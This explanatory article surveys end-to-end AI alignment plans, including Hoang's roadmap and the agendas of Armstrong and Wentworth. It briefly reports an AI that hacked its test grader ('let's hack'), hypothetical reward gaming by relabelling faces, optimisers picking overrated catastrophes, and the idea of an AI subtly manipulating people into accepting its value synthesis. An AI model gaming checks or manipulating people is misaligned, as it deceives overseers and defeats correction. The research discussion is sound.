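# Drafting a complete AI alignment plan first and refining its parts afterwards

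## What it means to plan the whole solution first

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and to keep them doing it as they become more capable. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity "to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values, or norms". It also lists two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and the system pursues the stand-in. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a case of misspecification in which an AI system being scored on programming tasks looked for flaws in the scoring, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving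 the problems.

How much a complete alignment plan must cover depends on what counts as solving alignment, and researchers disagree about that. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes several meanings of the word, including one on which an AI is aligned if it does what its users want, so making it better at its tasks counts as alignment work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem* requires a much longer plan, because people must build AI agents much smarter than themselves, avoid the bad forms of AI takeover, and get the main benefits of such AI, some of them from those same agents.

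Progress on the parts does not by itself produce a whole solution. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some parts of alignment are proving easier than researchers feared, while the hardest one, overseeing systems smarter than people, remains untouched. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, says there that the field is still working "on easy mode".

Some researchers plan the whole solution before they work on any part of it. They write an end-to-end plan, which names every step from today's knowledge to a safely aligned AI, with a rough sketch of any step that nobody can describe better yet. Then they look for missing steps by checking whether each step produces what the next one needs and whether the last would leave people with a safe system. They start detailed work only after that.

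Two researchers have documented the practice at length. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published an agenda in 2019 for turning one person's preferences into a utility function, and explained it in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). John Wentworth has written yearly posts since 2021, beginning with *The Plan*, about an approach that relies on interpretability, the research that tries to work out what a neural network represents and computes.

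A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It can be as simple as Armstrong's example of a rule-follower's function, which gives 1 to obeying all the rules and 0 to breaking any of them, or as complicated as a human being. Whether a utility function is the right thing to aim for is a separate dispute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating human preferences as the foundation of alignment.

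Neither Armstrong nor Wentworth commits to carrying out his plan as written. Armstrong numbered his agenda 0.9 and called it a prerelease. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth says that he is not really trying to make the plan happen. He uses it and other possible routes to find the problems that would block many of them.

### An early example: Hoang's roadmap

The idea of planning the whole solution predates both series of writings. Lê Nguyên Hoang's *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) split the problem into five steps and gave each a character's name, from Erin, who gathers the data, to Alice, who acts.

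Erin collects reliable data about the world, which is hard because the internet is full of fake and hacked material. Dave infers from the data what state the world is probably in. He should consider several interpretations, each with its own probability, and allow for tampering with the data. Charlie then scores how desirable each state is, by learning from people rather than from a programmer's list. Bob turns the scores into rewards, and Alice learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Hoang calls Alice the real danger because only she acts on the world, but the rewards she seeks depend on the other four.

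Hoang gives two arguments for planning the whole solution. A system is only as robust as its weakest part, and researchers who tackle only the safety problems they have already identified risk missing others. He describes his draft as "full of gaps and false good ideas". In the second step, for instance, Dave needs a language for describing the world that can itself change as the system gains ability. Hoang keeps this step in the roadmap even though he calls the area very open and uncharted.

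Splitting alignment into subproblems has since become common. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does it to make the problem more tractable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts technical work into specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying the result. To be an end-to-end plan, a list of topics must also include the claim that completing every item would solve alignment.

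### Two kinds of hole

Any such draft has holes, and Armstrong distinguishes two kinds. An implementation hole is a step that seems sound in principle but that nobody has yet worked out or built. A conceptual hole is a step for which no workable idea exists, so more work on the details cannot repair the plan.

Hoang's roadmap probably has both implementation holes and conceptual holes. Storing data so that nobody can alter it undetected looks like an implementation hole, because he can point to existing cryptographic methods that someone has to adapt. The language for world models is closer to a conceptual hole, because he has no method to point to.

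The difference matters because, Armstrong argues, engineers can apply a lot of machine learning to a step with an implementation hole and have a fair chance of getting something usable. With a conceptual hole, they would be training a system to do something that nobody has managed to describe.

It is hard to tell implementation holes from conceptual ones in advance. Armstrong saw many implementation holes in his own agenda and no large conceptual ones. But he added that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who hoped to make great strides towards AI in a single summer, could have said the same with some justification.

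### Why begin with the whole

Armstrong gives three reasons in his agenda for working in this order. The most persuasive is that a complete draft reveals impossibilities early. He deliberately left many steps as stubs to check whether anything ruled out the approach before anyone spent years on one part of it.

He had already run into one such obstacle. In a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, he and a co-author asked whether an observer can work out both what an agent wants and how rational it is from its behaviour alone. He told the Future of Life Institute that this is mathematically impossible. For example, someone who loses every game of chess could be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. So a plan cannot rely on watching people and deducing their preferences, however good the data, unless it also assumes something about how people's choices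 relate to their wants. Hoang, for instance, suggests inferring preferences on the assumption that humans choose by reinforcement learning.

Hoang's preference step runs into a second impossibility result. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, shows that no method of merging people's rankings of three or more options can always respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options without regard to the others, unless one person dictates the outcome. Hoang therefore gave up on an ideal merging of preferences, settled for scores good enough to avoid catastrophe, and suggested a voting method based on something like the median judgment. This change took little effort because his plan was still a sketch, but it would have been much more painful for a team that had spent five years perfecting an ideal merging procedure.

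Planning the whole solution first also helps set the standard for each part, because nobody can say whether a part is good enough without knowing what it is for. Armstrong's example is symbol grounding, the problem of how a symbol, or a pattern of activity in a brain, comes to refer to something in the world. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, but Armstrong needs only enough of a solution to identify what a person's preferences are about. He therefore proposes a test based on prediction, which is far less demanding than what a philosopher would require. If a pattern of neural firing supposedly stands for rabbits, it should help predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to talk about rabbits.

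Knowing how a part's output will be used can also add requirements for that part. In Hoang's roadmap, Charlie's step must output a score for the state of the world and an estimate of how uncertain that score is, because Bob needs both to set the rewards properly. Someone working on preference learning alone would have no particular reason to discover this.

Armstrong's remaining reason is that purely local improvement tends to stall. Suppose designers try to learn what people want by asking them. People sometimes lie, so the designers add exceptions for situations where people benefit from lying, until they can think of no more. That may mean the method works, or it may mean only that their intuition has reached its limit and a powerful AI will soon meet situations they never thought of. If they know what the method is meant to measure (for Armstrong, what the person's own mental model ranks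 as better), they can explain why a lie is an error and recognise new errors of the same sort. Wentworth makes the related point that engineers could keep improving a glider's range forever without reaching the moon.

Research in general does not require planning the whole solution first. People have developed plenty of technology by improving what they had, but they usually had a score to measure their progress, as a programmer does with a chess engine or an image classifier. Armstrong accepts that trial and error works well in those cases. His argument applies where no such score exists. He thinks human values are one such case, because anyone who could check an answer against what people really want would have more or less solved the problem already.

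### A small calculation

The following figures are invented, to illustrate why a missing step matters so much. Suppose a plan has five steps, all five must succeed, and the success of one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that the whole plan works is then the product of the five separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

| The five steps | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| Four at 95%, one missing | 0% |
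| Four at 95%, and a long shot at 10% for the missing one | about 8% |
| Five at 60% | about 8% |
| Four at 60%, one at 90% | about 12% |

The plan with four excellent steps cannot succeed while it has a gap, however much those four are improved. Filling the gap with a bad idea that has a one-in-ten chance of working makes the plan as likely to succeed as the one that is mediocre throughout. In the mediocre plan, improving any step helps, and raising one from 60% to 90% makes the whole plan 1.5 times as likely to succeed. This is the reason for accepting rough steps first and refining them later.

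Multiplying the steps' probabilities can mislead, most obviously when the steps are not independent. If all five 60% steps depended on one common fact, such as whether a network's concepts are readable at all, they would succeed or fail together, and the plan would have a 60% chance instead of 8%. Dependence can also lower the plan's chance, because success at one step can make another harder. Hoang hopes that his subproblems are independent enough for people to tackle separately, but by his own account, the more influence Alice has at the last step, the more people will want to corrupt the data that Erin collects at the first.

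The calculation also treats an unfinished plan as worthless, which is too harsh. Armstrong estimated that his agenda had about a 10% chance of leading to aligned AI by its own route, and a 95% chance of producing some ideas that would be very useful to other approaches. Anyone who accepts the second estimate can reasonably work on a step of a plan that will probably fail. The zero in the table means only that nobody has a workable idea today, and somebody may have one next year, possibly while working on something else.

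### What the plan asks of a single result

Someone with an end-to-end plan judges each piece of research by whether it changes the whole plan's chance of success. This requires a fixed goal, so Carlsmith opens his series of essays on solving alignment by defining which version of the problem he means.

One plan might be to find the part of an AI that holds its goal and write a better goal into it. Suppose a team manages this in small networks that steer through mazes. The method is slow and fails in three networks out of ten, but where it works, the network heads for the new target, even in mazes unlike any it trained on. This result passes because it turns a step that was only a phrase into something engineers can try to improve, although no one knows whether the method would work in a large system.

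A second team might study a leading language model and raise the share of its internal features that they can accurately label in plain English from 80% to 90%. This would be harder and more impressive than the maze study. But it would do almost nothing for this plan, because nobody could yet tell from the labels which features make up the model's goal, or whether it has one.

The same labels might pass under a plan to monitor a model for signs of deception while it runs, where better labels could be just what is needed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some developers have begun to use interpretability this way, though it remains unclear how often the new techniques beat simpler ones. A negative result can also pass. If a third team proved that large networks do not keep their goals in any one place, the people behind the goal-writing plan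 would have to abandon their approach, but they would benefit from learning this at the sketching stage.

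## Writing the first complete draft: Stuart Armstrong's 2019 agenda

Armstrong posted his agenda online in June 2019. He describes how to derive a utility function that an AI could pursue from one person's brain at one moment. The AI would do most of the inferring, and people would supply the assumptions it cannot discover itself. He starts with those assumptions because of the impossibility result he had helped to prove.

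### Why watching people is not enough

The bad chess player who may want to win or want to lose is a small case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner holds all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation:

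π = p(R)

They let the observer know π perfectly. Even so, for any reward function at all, some planner turns it into exactly this behaviour. (One planner that always works ignores the reward and outputs π regardless.)

Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does not solve this problem, because a realistic account of the person's desires and biases takes longer to write down than some absurd explanations. One absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform and are perfectly rational. A third is that they hate every one of those actions and are perfectly irrational, always choosing what they like least.

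A realistic account also has a counterpart with the opposite reward, and its description is hardly any longer. If a new planner p′ does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, then p′(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person who wanted the reverse of everything would behave identically. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and someone who already knew the right answer could rig a language to make it short.

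So an AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which it cannot learn from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

### From mental models to a utility function

Armstrong's own normative assumption is that people's preferences are contained in their mental models. A partial preference compares situations within such a model that differ in one respect. For example, someone thinking about the cinema pictures the film, themselves, and a friend who either comes or doesn't, and prefers the version where the friend comes. The model omits nearly all of the universe. An earlier post, *Partial preferences and models*, uses the example of choosing between running and walking, where the model might include tiredness and future health, or just "the monster behind me with the teeth".

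The impossibility result does not cover mental models, because they are part of the brain's workings rather than behaviour. An AI still has to find them, and Armstrong's predictive test for symbol grounding is meant to help with this. He recognises that somebody could cheat on the test, since with enough freedom in defining patterns of brain activity, they could find one that matches almost anything.

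People have very few mental models in mind at any moment, so the AI has to ask about the rest, but asking can create new preferences. Armstrong therefore allows only one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that do not take the person far from their present state of mind. He would allow "Imagine that you and your family are in space", for example, but not a long story that leads the listener towards an answer.

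The AI next generalises the answers. A fear of that particular alley becomes a dislike of violence and theft in any possible world, though it still covers only that one concern. To combine such preferences the AI must put them on a common scale, because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. Armstrong's choice in the Future of Life Institute podcast is mean-max scaling, which gives the best possible outcome a 1 and the average outcome a 0:

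scaled score = (score − average) ÷ (best − average)

The AI multiplies each scaled score by a weight for how strongly the person feels, then adds up the results. An invented example has three outcomes and two preferences, the first for winning arguments at work and the second for getting on with colleagues.

| Outcome | Winning: raw, scaled | Getting on: raw, scaled | Total, weights 2 and 1 | Total, weights 1 and 1 |
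|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1 | 0, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4, −0.2 | 6, 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 1, −0.8 | 3, 0 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

With weights of 2 and 1, outcome A ranks above B. But the person might also have a meta-preference, a wish that they cared less about winning. If that cuts the first weight from 2 to 1, B ranks above A. The ranking switches when the first weight is about 1.67.

The example also shows a weakness in the scaling: adding an option nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of two others. An outcome D with raw scores of 1 and 5 is worse than B on both counts, but adding it shifts the averages to 4 and 3.5. With the original weights of 2 and 1, A now totals 0.6 and B totals 1, so B ranks above A even though the person feels the same about both as before. One of the conditions in Arrow's theorem on voting rules out this kind of dependence on other options. Armstrong admits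 that he could not find a scaling with all the formal properties one would want, but he considers several scalings acceptable.

Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity differently because he thinks they are more fragile. Wanting to understand black holes personally is an identity preference, while wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world. By default, the AI combines identity preferences with a smooth minimum, which mostly follows the lowest score but lets the others count a little. Suppose one future scores 1 for honesty and −0.6 for generosity, and another scores 0.1 for each. The first has the higher sum, 0.4 to 0.2, but the second has the higher smooth minimum because the person does not have to give up being generous.

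Meta-preferences can change these defaults as well as the weights. According to the summary in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the AI works from the top level down and updates its procedure after each level. Each meta-preference may refer only to those below it, which prevents loops. But higher levels do not automatically override lower ones, so a vague wish to follow some formal code of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

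### What Armstrong left rough on purpose

Armstrong acknowledges that many of these choices look arbitrary. He wanted an adequate synthesis and distrusted elegance. Philosophers often favour reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises their values until their values and meta-preferences all agree. Armstrong objects that very simple values reach that state most easily, so seeking it tends to discard things people care about. He wrote a story about a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and creates a series of increasingly compassionate successors. They come to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally they remove the humans to protect the mountains. Each version satisfies the wishes of the one before, but nothing checks the later versions against the person who started the process.

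The agenda includes defaults so that the procedure can finish. The procedure must produce a utility function even for a person who has no view on how to balance long-term and short-term desires, so the agenda sets a default balance. Someone who thinks staying thin should count for more than eating the cake in front of them can change that balance.

Armstrong's standard for the method is that small changes to it should not turn a good result into a disaster. He gives the example of a person split about evenly between total and average utilitarianism, two moral theories that disagree about whether a larger population is better in itself. A powerful AI might build a very different world for a 45–55 split than for a 50–50 split. But the person was never split exactly 50–50, so if one of those worlds is acceptable to them, the other should be too. That seems a sensible standard for a draft with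 so many unfinished parts, but it is demanding, and the agenda does not show that the method meets it. Armstrong himself gives the whole route low odds of success.

### Reading the agenda in reverse

Armstrong built the agenda piece by piece, and it began to seem inevitable to him only afterwards. To explain why, he imagines that people have aligned a powerful AI without relying on a single trick or keeping it as a limited tool, and that it behaves well in situations nobody foresaw. Their solution must then include an answer to what counts as a preference, how conflicting preferences combine, and what meta-preferences do. Nearly all the problems on his list "will have had to have been solved", directly or indirectly.

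He concedes that a lot depends on the phrase "directly or indirectly". One reader of the agenda imagined a theory of agents good enough to build an AI that reliably tries to help a particular person. Such an AI might handle conflicting preferences well without anyone on the project having defined a partial preference. Another reader imagined a program that searches a physical model of the world for parts that behave like agents and reports an approximate utility function for each. It would resolve contradictions as it did this, with no separate step for combining preferences. That reader thought the hard part was deciding which piece of the world has preferences.

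The argument in reverse therefore shows which questions a successful project will have answered, but not which tasks researchers must do themselves. It supports Armstrong's search for a definition of preferences better than it supports his method for combining them. This would probably not bother him much, because he told the Future of Life Institute that identifying the mental models matters more than the combining, though people have strong opinions about the latter.

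Armstrong needs a separate argument to dismiss limited tools. He accepts that people can supply the judgement for a while by choosing which questions to put to a contained AI, but he expects this to fail gradually as AI becomes more powerful and people face situations unlike any they have known.

### How rough the result can be

The ideal utility function would draw on millions of answers to questions that nobody will ever ask. Armstrong expects a real AI to compute something quite different, but argues that this would still avoid disasters. For example, an AI might consider ending all meaningful human contact because contact sometimes hurts. People can easily see that a proper synthesis of their preferences would reject this, and a very intelligent AI could see it too, so it would not go ahead.

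A commenter objected that the procedure for working out the utility function is separate from the AI that later pursues it, so it cannot use the AI's intelligence. Armstrong replied that he meant an AI that already has a definition of the ideal and approximates it itself. The commenter then asked how to tell the AI to aim at that ideal, and how to know that it captures what people care about. Armstrong pointed to the symbol grounding step and to his arguments elsewhere in the agenda, and agreed that both questions need more research. The reassurance about rough approximations thus depends on solving symbol grounding fairly well.

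There is a mathematical version of the claim, which Wentworth states in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). Let U be what people really want and V the approximation, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any outcome. The AI picks v, the best outcome according to V. The truly best outcome is u. Then:

U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

The first step holds because V overrates v by at most ε, the next because the AI preferred v to u, and the last because V underrates u by at most ε. If outcomes score between −100 and 100 and V is never wrong by more than 1, people lose at most 2 points.

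The word "never" is essential because the AI could choose the one outcome that V badly overrates. Suppose there are a million outcomes, the best of them is worth 1, and V is right to within 0.01 about all but one. That one is a catastrophe worth −100, and V scores it at 2. The average error is still only about 0.01, but the AI searches for the highest score and so chooses the catastrophe. Wentworth's example is the story of the Soviet nail factory. The number and weight of nails are decent measures of output until somebody tries hard to maximise them. When planners counted nails, the factory produced useless thumbtacks, and when they weighed nails, it produced useless lumps of metal.

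Armstrong's proof requires only that V does not much overrate the outcome the AI picks or much underrate the best one. It would still hold if V were far too pessimistic about most other outcomes. So he can be right that the result might be good even if U and V are far apart. But V must not overrate any disaster within the AI's reach, including those nobody has thought of, and his loneliness example covers only a disaster that everybody can recognise.

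Armstrong tries to limit the danger by giving ambiguous, extreme situations a slightly negative score. The future may be technologically wild, as long as familiar moral concepts still apply to it. *Star Trek* counts as familiar because its writers made it for people living now. A race of people who were bred to want slavery but do not enjoy it does not count, because wanting and enjoying no longer go together. The precaution is reasonable, but it works only if the AI can tell when a concept has stopped applying.

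### Other objections and his replies

One reader questioned the claim that standard machine learning could generalise partial preferences to all possible worlds. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong answered that this problem belongs to the symbol-grounding step, and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it. Assigning the problem to that step does not solve it either. Nobody has a method for detecting consciousness in an arbitrary system, so this looks like a conceptual hole by Armstrong's own definition, although he saw no large ones in the agenda.

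Other readers doubted that a utility function was the right form. Armstrong chose one mainly for its stability. A person who trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry for maple, and then maple for mousse will notice the circle and stop, and where they stop depends on the order of the offers. He expects pressures like this to push people towards utility functions anyway, so he would rather construct a good one deliberately. He adds that a utility function can represent almost any pattern of preferences.

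One commenter accepted that, but worried about the conversion because every translation is another chance for error. For example, someone who wants a robot to accept correction cares about how it makes decisions, and they would have to translate this into scores for states of the world. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* contains a deeper objection, which is that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be compared on a common scale. If so, the mean-max step would add a comparison that the person never made. Armstrong has a partial answer. He admits that constructing the function may lose things in practice, and he relies on the person's meta-preferences to protect what matters most to them.

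The objection that has held up best is that a sufficiently capable AI would work out human preferences unaided, so researchers should concentrate on making it want to satisfy them. Armstrong replied that the facts alone do not determine "what humans want". An AI could discover both what people say they want and what they would agree to after reflection, but choosing between these takes an assumption. His critic thought the impossibility result made an explicit preference-learner hard to design but did not prevent a generally capable system from picking up human preferences.

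The critic has a point, because an AI need not learn from behaviour alone. Human writing is full of people explaining one another's motives and mistakes, and it also contains the normative assumptions they share. Armstrong told another commenter that the methods used to recognise pictures of cats might, with the right data, learn how people model each other's minds. He did not think this would settle what people want in situations they have never considered. An AI that understands human preferences also would not necessarily act on them.

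### Whether the draft is complete

Armstrong's procedure produces one person's utility function, and if that person is cruel, the function will reflect their cruelty. The procedure corrects factual mistakes, such as wanting to date someone in the false belief that it would bring happiness, but it doesn't correct bad values. Armstrong left the problem of combining different people's preferences outside the agenda, though he sketched an approach that removes any desire for others to suffer and then adds the functions together. This approach still has to distinguish enjoying a win at chess from enjoying the loser's misery.

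Two omissions worried Armstrong more. People want to go on learning morally, and he could not fully distinguish that from letting their values drift at random. They also tend to reject any account of their values simply because a machine produced it. He compared this to a Gödel sentence, a self-referential statement in logic that its own system cannot prove, because the best synthesis of people's values would be one that nobody used. He suggested involving people in constructing the synthesis, and also that the AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting it, which alarmed some readers.

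He names further problems that would remain even if everything in the agenda worked, including infinite utilities and keeping an AI's goals stable as it changes. Another reader asked what the utility function would take as its input, since an AI needs its own model of the world before it can apply a human's concepts. The agenda is therefore incomplete as an end-to-end plan, because it sketches every step from a brain to a utility function but mostly lists topics for other people to work on between a utility function and a safe AI.

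### After version 0.9

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he would refine the agenda in response to feedback before releasing version 1. Whether or not he finished it, he published first on individual parts of the agenda and then on a different central problem. In *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, he redefined partial preferences to allow circles, such as the belief that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise around the coast. He then needed a way to turn circles into a utility function, which his earlier definition had not required.

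In February 2022, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman started a company in Oxford called Aligned AI. The EA Forum's *Aligned AI* page describes it as a benefit corporation working on value extrapolation, which means carrying a value from the situations where people learned it into new ones. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session that March, Armstrong called solving value extrapolation "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

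Commenters on *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022) asked what had changed. Armstrong answered, in part, that progress on this problem would help alignment in general, without the risk of "one error detected and all the work is useless". A long chain of steps, like the 2019 agenda, carries that risk. He still planned to satisfy one person first and generalise later.

The new problem grew out of the old draft's weakest point, the places where concepts stop applying. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Face and word always agree, so the AI has no reason to distinguish them. Once it can edit the text, it could earn its reward by writing "happy" over a miserable face. Armstrong wants the AI to notice when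 the two features no longer agree and to generate several possible meanings of the reward.

He also hoped that this would solve part of symbol grounding. An AI that learns from videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is more videos, but it should not find it much harder to come up with the idea that its goal concerns the actual people. He told AXRP that he strongly believed this but had not proved it. By then he considered the feasibility of extrapolation "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one", whereas his 2019 agenda had been nearly all theory.

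Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report one such experiment in *CoinRun*. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the coin lies at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. Their agent, ACE, correctly extended the goal of getting the coin to levels where running right did not achieve it. Armstrong also worked on policy. The OECD's profile, *Stuart Armstrong*, lists a March 2023 article he co-wrote urging the EU to address AI systems that manipulate people's preferences.

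CoinRun falls far short of the evidence Armstrong had said would convince him. When a commenter asked in 2022 how he would know he had solved value extrapolation, he compared the question to asking NASA in 1968 how it would know it could land on the moon. He wanted theory, tests of the parts, attempts to break the method, and an examination of the AI's internal workings. One test he proposed was to give an AI a list of human moral principles and see whether it could run a school.

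## Choosing which part to refine: John Wentworth's yearly plans

By 2022 Armstrong had moved from a long chain of steps to a single problem whose solution would help many approaches. Wentworth chooses problems of this kind from the start.

Wentworth explains the method in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* by comparing two people. A high-school student who wants to be a doctor can treat the plan as a list of things to do, because college, medical school and residency are known steps. Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 had no such list, because the theories of the day didn't work, the first attempts failed, and it wasn't obvious which assumption was wrong.

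Wentworth thinks the amplifier builder should sketch several routes and then work on the robust bottlenecks, the subproblems that block many of them. He would make sure he could build prototypes quickly, even from odd materials, and look for ways to see the fields and charges inside them. When a result looked weird, he would find out exactly which variables he had to control to reproduce it. This work is useful whichever design wins. It might also have drawn attention to the purity of the silicon and to the surfaces between materials, both of which turned out to be crucial. (The example is a little convenient, since Wentworth knew the answer when he picked it.)

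Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher's favourite route has a 30% chance of being the one that events follow, two others have 20% and 10%, and the remaining 40% belongs to routes nobody has thought of. Work on a step that only the favourite needs has a 30% chance of mattering, while work on a step that all three need has at least a 60% chance, or 80% if half of the unknown routes need it too.

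Armstrong refined a single draft by asking what it still lacked, whereas Wentworth asks which problem would still need solving if his draft turned out to be wrong. His main plan is only his guess at the most likely path. In 2021 that path led to an AI that learns human values and optimises for them. A year later he thought corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, was probably a better first target, but his research agenda hardly changed.

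Wentworth suggests checking whether a bottleneck is robust by seeing whether people with different agendas converge on it. He thought two other alignment theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had converged on his by 2022. This is fairly weak evidence, because Garrabrant had published little on the subject and Wentworth was relying partly on conversations with him.

Wentworth also has a rule, which he explained to a reader in 2022, that a plan may count on other people only for what they would do anyway. He can write a paper in the hope that specialists in complex systems find the problem irresistible, but he can't assume that a large AI company will become well run just because his plan depends on it.

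### From a box of gas to an AI's goal

The route Wentworth considers most likely to end well starts with understanding natural abstractions, the concepts that many different minds would form because of how the world is structured. Researchers would use that understanding to read an AI's concepts and look among them for a good alignment target. They would then find the part of the AI that holds its goal and write the target into it, a step he calls retargeting the search.

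His standard example of a natural abstraction, which he repeats in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision made an error ten times larger, an error in the twentieth decimal place would ruin the prediction after about twenty collisions. Soon the only facts about the starting state that help predict the gas are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all end up with the same three numbers.

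Natural latents, which Wentworth developed with David Lorell, turn this into a mathematical condition. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and a summary Λ. The summary must account for everything the parts have in common, so that for anyone who knows Λ, one part says nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ must also be recoverable from either part alone. If 2,000 tosses of a bent coin are split into two halves, the coin's bias satisfies both conditions, at least approximately. A full list of the first thousand tosses satisfies the equation but can't be recovered from the second thousand. The number 7 can be recovered from either half, but it doesn't explain why both halves have too many heads.

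If two minds each find a summary that meets both conditions exactly, their summaries must agree, in the sense that each determines the other. X₁ alone determines the second mind's summary, and so does X₂ alone. Given the first mind's summary, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and two independent variables can each determine the same quantity only if that quantity is constant. So the second summary is fixed once the first is known, and the same argument holds with the summaries swapped.

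Translating between a person's concepts and an AI's would require this sort of guarantee. But the guarantee applies only to minds that use such summaries, and it doesn't establish how a neural network stores them. Wentworth hopes for what he calls a grand theorem, which would show that systems shaped by training or evolution tend to develop internal structures that match the natural abstractions around them.

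Wentworth leaves the choice of target until late in his plan because he expects it to depend on what the AI's concepts can express. He had ignored corrigibility because the usual lists of requirements looked like a collection of tricks. Then Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about corrigibility earlier, argued in conversation with him that if people value being able to correct an AI, anyone who wants to express human values mathematically has to express corrigibility too. Wentworth concluded in *The Plan − 2022 Update* that corrigibility might be a natural concept, and that researchers should look to see whether it is.

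### Why so many routes run into abstraction

To align an AI by reading and editing its internals, researchers must first know which components to read. A technique called ROME looks for simple components of a network's weights that seem to match human concepts, and then edits them. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth argues that ROME doesn't work robustly because those components were chosen for being easy to measure. The right components depend on the network and the world it learned from, so researchers have to discover them.

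A theorist trying to understand agents meets a similar problem. Suppose the theorist wants to determine whether a physics simulation of something like a bacterium contains anything that reliably copies itself. Wentworth guesses that 80% of the work is defining what makes one thing a copy of another. The problem also arises with goals. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, which is different from wanting to believe that it is healthy. A machine can respect that difference only if it can identify the actual tree that the person's concept refers to.

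Others think unsolved philosophical problems are holding up alignment, because people are bad at working out what they want. Wentworth answers that 60–80% of philosophy is finding precise versions of intuitive concepts, so a theory of abstraction would help with philosophy too.

His model of a good definition comes from information theory. Zero correlation between a secret and a device's radio signal doesn't guarantee that the signal leaks nothing. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device broadcasts the secret's square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper learns whether the secret was 0. Zero mutual information does guarantee that nothing leaks, however clever the eavesdropper. Wentworth wants equally robust definitions of "copy", "agent" and "value". Because of the 2ε bound, he accepts approximations as long as they never fail badly.

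These examples are good evidence that the word "abstraction" comes up in many problems, but weaker evidence that one piece of research would solve them all. A theory of what makes two bacteria copies of each other might not help much in deciding which parts of a network to read. If so, "abstraction" is a name for several separate bottlenecks.

### Whether neurons are an arbitrary unit

Wentworth gives the neuron as one example of a unit that researchers chose because it was easy to measure. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional models meant to separate a network's activity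 into cleaner features. Wentworth argued that these features could also be the wrong unit.

Findings from 2026 suggest that neurons were a better choice than either of them thought. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). In October, Nick Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of the poles in one open language model have one main job (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

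Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers misread the famous examples. The cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars both have. Other neurons seem to have started with one job and expanded it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as a single job.

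Shone and Dunlap (2026) took a different approach to the question in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they worked on for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output, and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

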